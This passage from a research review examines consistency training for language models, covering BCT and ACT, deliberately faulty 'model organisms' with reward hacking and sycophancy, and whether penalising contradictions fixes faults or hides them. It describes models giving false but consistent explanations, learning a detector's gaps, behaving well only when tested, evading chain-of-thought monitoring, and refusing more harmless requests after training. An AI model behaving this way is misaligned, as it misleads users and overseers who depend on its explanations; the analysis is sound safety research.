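Chua and colleagues argue that consistency, not correctness, is the key requirement for faithfulness, because they, like Mayne and colleagues, define faithfulness by how well an explanation predicts the model's behaviour. BCT improves faithfulness by that standard, since the model's reasoning on an unbiased question becomes a better guide to its answer on a biased one. But a lending model trained to ignore postcodes could still base its decisions on surnames and give income as the reason.

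The model's answers also became more predictable only for some changes. The researchers wrote ten paraphrases of each question and measured how much the answers varied. The entropy of the answers was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after either BCT or control training, so learning to ignore a user's opinion did not teach the model to ignore changes in wording.

Side effects on ordinary tasks were small. Accuracy on unbiased questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, a slightly smaller drop than in the control, and scores for following instructions hardly changed. But on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. The model had apparently learned to disregard some text it was supposed to use.

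This could matter more outside the experiment, where users often know something about what they are asking. The training suggestions favoured random options, so they contained no information about the right answer. A model that learns never to move towards a user's view will resist a mistaken student, but it may also give too little weight to a doctor's description of a patient.

### Matching the model's internal activations

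In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model handle the two prompts alike. They first tested the idea without training. While Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, processed a biased question, they replaced its activations with those from the unbiased version. The share of answers that avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86%, or to 65% when they replaced the activations in only one layer.

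Their training method, ACT, aims to produce a similar effect permanently:

ACT loss = average of ‖h(biased prompt) − h₀(unbiased prompt)‖²

Here h is the model's activations during training and h₀ is the original model's activations, which stay fixed. The average covers every layer, but only the text at the end that both prompts share. Matching every position made training unstable. ACT never trains on a response, so it does not specify what the model should write.

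ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy about equally across four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without lowering accuracy on ordinary exam questions. ACT was much less effective than direct replacement on Gemma 2 2B, where 64% of answers avoided sycophancy after ACT.

The methods differed more on jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in text designed to make the model comply. After BCT, jailbreaks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 5.7% of the time on average, compared with 38.1% after ACT. But BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous. It answered 75.5% of these, compared with 88.3% after ACT.

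BCT and ACT also appear to change the model in different ways. During BCT training on Gemma 3 4B, activations on the two prompts moved further apart, while ACT barely raised the probability of the unbiased response on the biased prompt. A model can therefore learn to give the same answer without processing the two prompts the same way. Irpan and colleagues switched off Gemini's reasoning mode for all their experiments and measured its answers, so the results provide little evidence about its explanations.

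In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested two further internal targets on instruction-tuned models, which have already been trained to act as assistants. One was attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Matching it reduced the biased reasoning rate to about 2% of its original level, averaged over five models, which was a better result than BCT's. The other was the output of an intermediate stage that processes each token, and matching it reduced the rate to 19% of its original level.

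BCT did better on another problem. After users repeatedly reject its answers, Gemma 3 27B starts to write replies that resemble distress. BCT nearly eliminated these replies, but all three methods that match internal states made them more frequent. A method's success against sycophancy therefore does not reliably predict its effect on other behaviour.

### Starting with a faulty model

Copying the unbiased response helps only if that response is good. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute examined what happens when the model already has a fault. They fine-tuned open models to each have one of four faults. Researchers call such deliberately faulty models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study.

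| Fault | Training that induced it | Average rate before consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Examples of exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 76.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | Risky financial advice, which led to harmful replies on other subjects | 18.0% |
| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambience went with high ratings | 40.3% |
| Sycophancy | About 20 arithmetic problems in which the model confirmed the user's correct answer | 77.6% |

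The researchers measured sycophancy by how often the model confirmed a wrong answer. They trained five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters five times each per fault, and two models with 70 billion parameters once each per fault, which produced 108 faulty models.

They then applied seven methods. Five of them have the model produce new responses, then fine-tune it on those responses:

- *Self-confidence* samples three responses and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average log-probability per token.
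- *Diverse decoding* generates responses in three different ways, and a separate model chooses the best.
- *Multi-view consistency* keeps an answer only if it matches the model's answer in at least one other format.
- *Self-refinement* has the model write a draft and then improve it.
- *Self-rewarding* has the model score its response out of five, and includes the score in the training text.

The other two were BCT and ACT. As a control, the researchers also fine-tuned models on their own single most likely response, a method they call greedy self-training.

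The next table gives the average change in each fault in percentage points, followed by the share of runs in which the fault became less frequent. The BCT and ACT figures come from the paper's table on those methods, and the rest come from its comparison with greedy self-training. All the figures are for the five smaller models or a subset of them.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
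|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 (44%) | 0.0 (45%) | +2.2 (28%) | +4.2 (12%) |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 (80%) | +0.2 (38%) | −3.9 (61%) | −1.7 (42%) |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 (44%) | −1.4 (74%) | +2.5 (36%) | +4.2 (20%) |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 (80%) | −5.3 (76%) | +0.1 (48%) | +7.8 (24%) |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 (40%) | −1.9 (68%) | −2.7 (60%) | +6.0 (24%) |
| BCT | −48.5 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) | −13.2 (70%) | +10.0 (35%) |
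| ACT | −55.2 (100%) | −17.2 (95%) | +9.5 (30%) | +18.8 (10%) |
| Greedy self-training | −7.1 (70%) | −0.8 (80%) | +1.2 (40%) | −0.7 (30%) |

BCT and ACT had the largest effects, both good and bad. They greatly reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but sycophancy rose. It fell in only 2 of 20 runs with ACT, which is very unlikely to be chance, and in 7 of 20 with BCT, which is not statistically significant. Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in a quarter of runs.

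Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its text gives diverse decoding's average effect on reward hacking as −21.5 points, not −27.7, probably because that figure includes the two larger models. It also reports 602 runs in total, but its statistical tests cover 682. The 80-run difference would arise if the total of 602 counted BCT and ACT runs only once.

A more serious problem is that BCT and ACT seem to have damaged the models. Average scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%, were 25.7% after BCT and 28.2% after ACT, compared with 52% to 53% for the other five methods. A model that can no longer do a task may also be unable to cheat at it, so part of the fall in reward hacking could be due to lost ability. The rise in sycophancy is also uncertain, because a damaged model may give replies that neither agree with the user nor correct them, and the judge model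 had to label every reply as one or the other. The extent of the damage is unclear, since another table in the paper gives much lower MMLU scores for the other five methods too.

The study also measured the models' behaviour, not their explanations of it, so a fall in reward hacking does not show that the remaining explanations became more accurate.

### Choosing the highest-scoring output

Africa and Mani offer a mathematical account of when choosing among a model's outputs will make a fault worse. Suppose a method samples k independent outputs, gives each a score and keeps the highest-scoring one. The result depends on how the score is related to the fault:

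η(s) = P(output is faulty | its score is s)

If the chance that an output is faulty never falls as its score rises, the chosen output will be faulty at least as often as one drawn at random, and a larger k cannot reduce that rate. If the chance never rises with the score, the chosen output will be faulty no more often than a random one, and a larger k cannot increase the rate.

The proof uses the fact that the highest of k scores is at most t only if all k scores are. The probability of this is P(S ≤ t)ᵏ, which shrinks as k grows. More samples therefore push the chosen score up, and the fault rate follows η.

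For example, suppose that half of a model's outputs score high and half score low, and that 60% of the high-scoring outputs are faulty compared with 40% of the others. A random output is faulty 50% of the time. The highest-scoring output in a sample of three comes from the high-scoring half 87.5% of the time, so it is faulty 57.5% of the time (0.875 × 60% + 0.125 × 40%). With more samples, the rate approaches 60% but cannot exceed it.

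The proposition is sound, but it explains little of what happened in the experiments. In most cases η varied by less than 10 points between the lowest and highest scores. The chosen outputs could not then be more than 10 points better or worse than random ones, yet diverse decoding reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points. A second test varied k for reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | 1 output | 2 outputs | 4 outputs | 8 outputs | 16 outputs |
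|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −17.1% | −12.2% | −19.5% | −17.0% | −9.8% |
| Diverse decoding | −14.6% | +9.8% | +4.9% | −7.3% | −9.8% |
| Self-rewarding | −22.0% | −11.9% | −7.3% | 0.0% | −7.3% |

These are probably changes relative to the starting rate, because a related table reports a 39% fall from a rate of only 22.8%. The reductions were the largest or close to it with a single output, even though that leaves nothing to choose between.

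Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in distribution, meaning that the new training responses differ as a group from the model's usual outputs, whichever ones the method selects. The greedy self-training results support this for reward hacking and emergent misalignment, which both became less frequent in most runs without any selection. The researchers describe the evidence as incomplete and did not establish which feature of the responses matters.

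The cause of the rise in sycophancy is less clear. Greedy self-training did not raise it on average, so Africa and Mani attribute the rise to scoring and selection. But self-refinement, which raised sycophancy the most of the five response-generating methods, revises one draft and does not choose between outputs. Sycophancy fell slightly with diverse decoding, which does choose between them. In direct comparisons with greedy self-training, only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy significantly more. Greedy self-training reduced sycophancy in only 6 of 20 runs, so it was not clearly harmless.

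### Brittle and stable faults

Africa and Mani's broader explanation is that consistency training suppresses brittle faults, which change from one output to the next, and strengthens stable ones. How common a fault is before training cannot fully explain the results, because reward hacking and sycophancy started at almost the same rate (76% and 78%) but usually moved in opposite directions.

The effect of training on matching replies could depend on how much the faulty replies vary. Suppose that 24% of a model's replies give the same honest answer and 76% are faulty. If all the faulty replies are alike, as when a model praises every user's answer in the same way, 91% of matching pairs will be faulty, and training on them would strengthen the fault. If the faults take 19 different forms, each making up 4% of replies, only 35% of matching pairs will be faulty, and training on them would weaken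 it.

The researchers found some evidence of this difference when they compared the responses of an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model to the same prompts. The divergence was about ten times greater for reward hacking than for sycophancy. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of confirmation and praise, while reward hacks ranged from repeating a question to guessing the test cases. However, comparing two models does not measure how stable a fault is within either one. The reward-hacking prompts may also have been more varied than the arithmetic problems, which would produce more varied responses regardless of the fault.

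The classification is also partly made after the fact. The paper's conclusion counts emergent misalignment among the brittle faults, but the appendix describes it as coherent, goal-directed misbehaviour. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking became more frequent in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which would make the fault stable. This is plausible, but the distinction between stable and brittle faults cannot predict how a fault responds to training if that response decides how the fault is classified. A better test would measure a fault's stability before training the model.

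### Why sycophancy fell in one study and rose in another

Irpan and colleagues found that ACT reduced sycophancy, while Africa and Mani found that it increased it. These results need not conflict, because the two studies started with different models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary assistants that usually answered well when the user expressed no opinion, so training extended this good behaviour to prompts in which the user did express one. For jailbreaks, they kept only examples in which the model refused the request when it was made without the jailbreak. They warn that the same training could make a model consistently unsafe if there is no good behaviour to copy.

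Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic. The researchers say that even the responses to unbiased prompts were often sycophantic, so training would spread the fault. Among the methods that generate new responses, the rise in sycophancy depended heavily on the starting model. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but barely changed (−0.2 points) in the instruction-tuned version. Most people use instruction-tuned models, though developers sometimes apply consistency training before instruction tuning.

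An experiment by Gautam and colleagues supports the idea that the unbiased behaviour matters most. They fine-tuned models to misbehave only when a particular instruction was present. They then used BCT to train the models to respond with the instruction as they did without it, and misbehaviour fell to nearly zero. These models were also deliberately faulty, but they behaved well without the instruction, so BCT had good responses to train them on.

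This explanation fits Africa and Mani's example of sycophancy training less well. The unbiased prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the biased one adds that the user thinks it is 14. The unbiased prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so it is hard to see how the response to it could be sycophantic. The two prompts also end in different words, but according to the paper's appendix, both methods match the model's states or predictions at the end of the prompts. The training may therefore have matched up parts of the text that did not correspond, which could also help explain the low exam scores. Irpan and colleagues saw no comparable loss of ability.

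Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before any consistency training, and retesting the model afterwards at the size people will use. However, developers can only correct faults they know about. Irpan and colleagues could discard examples in which a model complied with a plainly harmful request, but a developer who did not know that the lender used postcodes would not know to remove them from the unbiased prompt.

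## Whether the penalty removes the fault or only its visible sign

A developer who does not know that a lending model uses postcodes may still notice that its explanations conflict. Suppose two applicants each earn £30,000 a year and ask for the same loan. The model accepts one and rejects the other because of their postcodes, but its explanations give £30,000 as enough to cover the repayments in the first case and too little in the second. If the developer penalises this contradiction, training could remove it in at least five ways.

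### Five routes to fewer contradictions

| Route | Second applicant | New explanation for the second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Decide better | Accepted, because the postcode no longer counts | £30,000 is enough |
| Report the real reason | Rejected | The postcode |
| Become vague | Rejected | The application as a whole fell short |
| Tell one false story | Rejected | Too little time in the present job, which happens to be true of this applicant and not of the other |
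| Learn the detector's gaps | Rejected | Earnings leave no margin for repayments, which the detector does not recognise as conflicting with "£30,000 is enough" |

The detector finds no contradiction in any of these cases, so the contradiction rate is the same for all five.

An applicant who learns that the postcode was the reason can complain about it, but one who gets the vague explanation learns nothing. The false story may do the most harm, because the applicant might wait a year, apply again with a longer record in the same job, and still be rejected. If the model has only learned which contradictions the detector misses, a person who reads both explanations can still see that they conflict.

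A penalty for contradiction does not favour honest ways of avoiding contradiction over other ways. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model already sometimes produces. Suppose that out of 16 sampled explanations, ten contradict an earlier one, five are vague and one honestly names the postcode. The vague explanations and the honest one avoid the penalty and earn the same reward. If training makes them more likely in equal proportion until the contradictions disappear, five explanations in six will be vague.

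Experiments have shown several of these routes. Hase and Potts got models to disclose the influence of a user's opinion, while in Cheah and colleagues' experiments the explanations became shorter and left out context. The image-and-text model that copied "celery" from a false caption gave a consistent explanation of something that was not in the picture. A single training run could also improve decisions on some questions and make explanations vaguer on others.

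### Two models with the same contradiction rate

Two models can have the same contradiction rate but make different numbers of errors. In the 1,000-answer example, there are 200 errors and 160 flagged answers, half of which are wrong. Suppose a penalty reduces the flagged answers to 40 in each of two models, and half of those are still wrong. One model has learned to answer better and now makes 100 errors, while the other still makes 200.

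| | Before the penalty | Model that improved | Model that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged answers | 160 | 40 | 40 |
| Errors among flagged answers | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Unflagged answers | 840 | 960 | 960 |
| Errors among unflagged answers | 120 | 80 | 180 |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 14.3% | 8.3% | 18.75% |
| Share of all errors that the check flags | 40% | 20% | 10% |

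A developer who looked only at the flags could not tell these models apart, because both have the same number of flags and each flag is as likely as before to mark an error. The models differ in how often their unflagged answers are wrong. The rate used to be one in seven. It is now one in twelve in the model that improved and nearly one in five in the other, so a user who trusted the second model's unflagged answers as much as before would trust them too much.

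The check also becomes worse at finding errors in the model that improved, flagging only 20% of them. A developer who planned to penalise contradictions in training and then monitor the finished model with the same check would need to measure again how well it finds errors, even if training had gone well.

Checking a sample of unflagged answers against the truth would distinguish the two models. Among 200 such answers, we would expect about 17 errors in one model and 37 or 38 in the other, and chance would rarely hide a difference that large. This check is impossible for questions whose answers nobody knows yet, which is where a developer would most like to use consistency as a substitute for it. The forecasting experiments are discouraging for that use, since enforcing consistency improved some forecasts and worsened others.

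Accuracy alone cannot show whether the penalty has removed the fault or only hidden it. A model that still makes 200 errors might have made its explanations vague, or it might have begun to give its real reasons, which would improve its explanations but not its answers.

### What a passed faithfulness test shows

A developer needs a test of faithfulness to tell an honest explanation from a false but consistent one. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the usual tests do not measure faithfulness. Most tests change the question or the chain of thought and record the effect on the answer. The researchers ran several on the same 11 open models, using 100 items from each of five tasks. The table gives the share of explanations that counted as faithful under each test, for three of the models on premise-and-hypothesis questions.

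| Change | Counted as faithful if | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest an answer | The answer stays the same, or the reasoning mentions the suggestion | 1% | 38% | 100% |
| Reword the start of the reasoning | The answer stays the same | 47% | 71% | 100% |
| Cut the reasoning short | The answer changes | 53% | 27% | 0% |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | The answer changes | 57% | 27% | 0% |
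| Insert a mistake in the reasoning | The answer changes | 58% | 18% | 0% |

The tests disagree on which version of Llama is more faithful. GPT-2, an early and weak model, gets perfect scores on two tests and zero on the other three because it hardly ever changes its answer. This looks like consistency when the answer is supposed to stay the same, but like ignoring its own reasoning when the answer is supposed to change.

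The disagreement that Parcalabescu and Frank take as support for their view is weaker evidence than it first appears. Cutting the reasoning short tests whether the answer depends on it, while suggesting an answer tests whether the reasoning leaves out an influence on the answer. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other even if each measured a real part of faithfulness.

Parcalabescu and Frank mainly argue that agreement between outputs does not reveal the process behind them, and this argument does not rely on these scores. Passing a test is also a provisional result, because it may mean only that nobody has yet found the change that would expose a conflict. They compare this to a police officer who has to question a suspect for hours. They also recall that models trained on premise-and-hypothesis questions seemed to be using the premise, and that researchers took some time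 to notice that the models could often answer correctly without it.

Suppose a hidden influence would show up in 1% of the changes a tester might make. If the tester picks changes at random, a test of 100 changes has a 37% chance of missing the influence, and a test of 300 has a 5% chance. These odds no longer apply once a developer has trained the model on the test. Training penalises the conflicts that the tester's usual changes expose, so those changes become less likely to reveal whatever influence remains.

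### Replies to Parcalabescu and Frank

One answer to this argument is that experiments can identify causes without anyone looking inside the system. Medical trials can show that a drug works before anybody knows how. Likewise, if changing only the postcode on a loan application changes the decision, an explanation that doesn't mention the postcode has left out a cause. This seems right, so a failed test can be evidence about faithfulness itself, but a passed test is weaker evidence because it covers only the changes that somebody tried.

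A failed test may not show that an explanation is unfaithful. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model may not recognise a biasing feature, in which case we should not expect its explanation to mention the feature. An inserted word may also shift the model's attention to another part of the question. And a model that can solve a problem without a chain of thought may ignore a mistake in the chain because it is still answering from the question.

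Mayne and colleagues and Chua and colleagues define faithfulness in terms of prediction, which avoids much of the problem. But to find out whether a penalty has taught the lender to give better false explanations, a developer still needs to know what causes its decisions.

More sensitive measurements can narrow the gap. Parcalabescu and Frank describe work by Siegel and colleagues (2024) that compares the probabilities of the possible answers before and after a change to the input. This could detect the influence of a word such as "secretly" even when the answer stays the same. Parcalabescu and Frank still class this as a test of self-consistency.

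They classify their own measure, CC-SHAP, in the same way, although it uses more information about how the model handles its input. It has three steps:

1. Hide different combinations of the input's tokens and estimate how much each token contributes to the probability of the answer.
2. Do the same for each token of the explanation, scale the contributions so that they are comparable, and average them.
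3. Compare the two sets of contributions:

CC-SHAP = 1 − cosine distance between the contributions to the answer and to the explanation

A score of 1 means that the answer and the explanation rely on the parts of the input in the same proportions. Average scores for the 11 models ranged from −0.37 to 0.35.

A high CC-SHAP score would not prove that an explanation was honest. Suppose the postcode, the income and the size of the loan contribute 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the lender's decision, and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to its explanation. The score would be 0.99, but the explanation could be that the applicant's income is too low, because CC-SHAP, like the LIME comparison, does not check the meaning of the text.

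Parcalabescu and Frank think future work may have to study the model's internal workings, but they do not expect this to settle everything. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much the computation behind an answer can differ from the computation behind its explanation before the explanation stops being faithful.

### Whether a false account can survive many checks

Pres and colleagues are more hopeful about consistency training. They argue that if the rules cover a rich enough set of inputs and evaluations, deceptive strategies will become harder for a model to sustain and easier for an auditor to discover.

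The lender's story about time in the present job shows why this could work. Suppose the story fits 95% of applicants and fails for the 5% who have a bad postcode but a long record in one job. One randomly chosen applicant would probably not expose it, but 20 would expose it 64% of the time, and 100 more than 99% of the time. The model would need an exception for each awkward case to maintain the story, while the true explanation would need none. A penalty that covered enough cases might therefore make giving the true explanation the easiest way to be consistent.

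What the checks cover matters more than how many there are. A thousand rewordings of one application would add almost nothing, because the false explanation fits that applicant. If time in the job correlated perfectly with postcode, no comparison of real applications would expose the false explanation, and the developer would have to invent applicants who broke the pattern. Vague explanations are hard to test even with extra cases, because they imply so little.

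Most of the rules Pres and colleagues describe also compare a model's outputs with each other, not with the truth. A model that had learned that penguins can fly could satisfy more of these rules by extending the error to related questions.

Using a rule in training also makes it less useful in an audit. A false account that survives training has satisfied the training rules, so an auditor who applies the same rules should not expect to find much. The argument that deception becomes easier to discover is therefore strongest for rules the developer has kept out of training.

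Pres and colleagues concede that consistency in behaviour and explanations does "not, by itself, guarantee transparency or honesty". They advise developers to use human feedback sparingly when deciding what counts as consistent, because plausible explanations easily persuade people. They also cite Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can amplify sycophancy.

Pres and colleagues' deeper worry is that strong consistency training could encourage a model to form a stable representation of itself. Learning thousands of separate links between the model's actions and its descriptions of them would be inefficient, so training may favour a general representation of how the model tends to behave. This could help the model recognise when somebody is testing it. A model with harmful aims might then behave well and explain itself consistently during tests, while pursuing those aims elsewhere.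 Pres and colleagues do not consider this a decisive objection, but they think separate evaluations for deception and awareness of testing are essential.

One reply is that a model trained to explain its behaviour faithfully might report an intention to deceive. But this depends on the training having produced faithful explanations rather than consistent false ones, which is the point in question.

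Pres and colleagues also hope that consistency training will generalise, much as training a model to follow some instructions teaches it to follow others. So far the evidence is mixed. Chua and colleagues' training carried over to new biases but not to rewordings, and Hase and Potts' training on cues did not carry over to more varied changes.

### Penalties on the chain of thought

Penalising a model for unwanted reasoning text can remove the text without changing the model's behaviour. This matters to developers who read chains of thought to check for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this kind of monitoring as potentially far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone, but warns that it may be fragile when training methods change.

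In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its first guidelines for documenting the safety of large reinforcement learning runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that one guideline is to keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to evade monitoring. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model.

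Keeping the reasoning from graders can be difficult. OpenAI found that graders had accidentally scored chains of thought during some of the training of its recent models, and investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the company's analysis, which presented evidence that it had not. This suggests that some exposure need not do obvious damage, but it is weaker evidence about a sustained penalty aimed at the reasoning itself. Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be a complete safeguard, since Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its reasoning text.

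In several proposed remedies for contradiction, another model reads the reasoning and influences what training rewards, which the guideline advises against. These models include CORA's classifier, Hase and Potts' simulator, Sivakumaran and colleagues' listeners, and the judge used by Zhao, Shah and colleagues.

Researchers who train on the chain of thought can reply that ordinary chains of thought are already not very faithful. Before Sivakumaran and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, its chains of thought omitted about a third of the hints that had changed its answers. Training that fills such gaps may be worth some risk. The opposing view is that an incomplete record is still useful as long as nobody has trained the model to make it look good. Whether the gain justifies the risk probably depends on the model's purpose. It may do so for a tutor that shows its working to pupils, but a developer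 watching for serious misconduct has more to lose.

### Whether the reason extends to later explanations

The case against training on an explanation is weaker when the model writes it after the answer than when it is a chain of thought. An explanation written afterwards cannot have helped to produce the answer. The model also writes it for the user, and ordinary training may already have rewarded it for sounding helpful and convincing. There is therefore less of an untouched record to preserve, and without further training the explanation may be a plausible invention.

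If a grader reads only the explanation and penalises visible conflicts, a model can earn the same reward by fixing the decision, giving the real reason or writing an explanation that is harder to fault. That reward doesn't depend on whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so the incentive problem is almost the same in both cases.

The guideline's reasoning is therefore a better argument against particular rewards than against all training on explanations. A reward that depends only on how the text reads gives the developer little protection, whereas one that compares the text with measured behaviour, as Cheah and colleagues' does, at least penalises some false explanations. Their word search was crude, but a developer can improve it and keep the comparison.

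A developer could also penalise contradictions only in the later explanation and keep the chain of thought away from graders. The chain of thought would then provide a partly independent check, limited by the fact that the same weights produce both texts. If the lender's reasoning discussed the postcode while its explanation cited only income, the mismatch would suggest that the penalty had taught it to conceal the reason. The developer would also have to leave the mismatch out of the penalty, since including it would put training pressure on the chain of thought.

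### A test that would separate repair from concealment

To measure a penalty's effect, a researcher could train two copies of a model on the same amount of data and apply the penalty to only one. The other copy serves as a control, because further training can change a model's answers and explanations even without the penalty. A stricter control would penalise the same number of outputs chosen at random, which would show how much of the effect came from penalising contradictions in particular.

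The researcher would then compare the two copies in five ways:

- *Withheld types of contradiction.* Training might use reworded questions and reversed comparisons, leaving conflicts between an explanation and the model's later answers for the test.
- *Withheld detectors.* A different kind of judge, and people reading a random sample that includes unflagged pairs, would look for contradictions that the training detector missed.
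- *Accuracy against known answers.* The researcher would report it separately for flagged and unflagged answers, since the two invented models differed in the second group.
- *Planted influences.* Before the penalty, the researcher would train the model to rely on something known, such as the postcode, and later check whether it still affected decisions and whether explanations mentioned it.
- *Vagueness.* Readers would count how many related questions each explanation settles, using the kind of questions that Chen, Zhong and colleagues gave their readers.

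Detectors withheld from training show how much of an improvement is specific to the training detector. Suppose the training detector flagged 160 answers before the penalty and 40 afterwards, while a withheld detector of similar accuracy flagged 160 and then 130. Most of the apparent improvement would come from contradictions that the training detector misses.

By planting a known influence in the inputs, a researcher can test whether the penalty has improved a model's decisions or only its explanations. Suppose the model assesses 200 pairs of loan applications, each pair differing only in postcode. Before the penalty, the decision changes in 60 pairs, and the explanation mentions the postcode in 6 of those. If the decision changes in only 10 pairs afterwards, the model has largely stopped using postcodes. If it still changes in 60 but the explanation mentions the postcode in 54 of them, the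 explanations have become more honest. If the figures are still 60 and 6, the influence is as hidden as before, even if the explanations have become more consistent.

Each route produces a different pattern across the measurements. The table assumes that a model takes only one route and that the postcode makes its decisions less accurate.

| Route | Accuracy | Contradictions found by withheld detectors | Effect of postcode on decisions | Mentions of postcode when it matters | Related questions settled |
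|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide better | Rises | Fall | Shrinks | Few cases left to test | About the same |
| Report the real reason | Same | Fall | Same | Rise | About the same |
| Become vague | Same | Fall | Same | Stay low | Fewer |
| Tell one false story | Same | Fall, unless the withheld types break the story | Same | Stay low | About the same |
| Learn the detector's gaps | Same | Stay high | Same | Stay low | About the same |

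Real results would be less clear, because a model can take several routes at once. The control copy would show which changes to expect without the penalty.

Published studies already contain versions of most of these parts:

| Part of the test | Studies with a version of it |
|---|---|
| Contradictions or influences withheld from training | Chua and colleagues (eight biases); Hase and Potts (new cues); Turpin and colleagues (five kinds of cue) |
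| A measure not used in training | Zhao and Daumé (a student model); Sivakumaran and colleagues (two tests of faithfulness); *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (a second way to measure the importance of words) |
| Accuracy against known answers | Chen, Singh and colleagues; CORA; Chua and colleagues; Sivakumaran and colleagues |
| Planted influences or faults | Cheah and colleagues; Hase and Potts; Chua and colleagues; Africa and Mani |
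| Vagueness | Chen, Singh and colleagues and Cheah and colleagues (length only) |
| Matched training without the consistency objective | Chua and colleagues; CORA (reward for correct answers only); Africa and Mani (greedy self-training) |

None of these studies combines all six. Chua and colleagues come closest, with withheld biases, known answers and a matched control, but they train a model to copy its unbiased response rather than penalising contradictory explanations. Their results also show why a study needs several measurements, since the biases influenced the model less but its explanations did not mention them more often.

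Vagueness is the least developed part. Length is a poor measure of it, and Chen, Zhong and colleagues' measure of generality is more suitable. Camburu's thesis also includes templates for filtering out uninformative explanations, which could catch the worst cases. But a model could learn to avoid a fixed list of phrases, just as it can learn what a detector misses.

Withheld detectors also become less reliable when they are used to select models. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on the withheld detectors, that version may have scored best partly because the detectors missed some of its contradictions. This can happen even if the detectors were never used to reward the model during training. The developer should therefore leave at least one detector unused until the choice is final.

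Planted influences are a limited test, however carefully it is run, because the researcher already knows to look for the postcode. Influences that the model picked up from ordinary training may be weaker, spread across many features, or hard to name in a sentence, and a model that learns to disclose a planted postcode may still leave them out.
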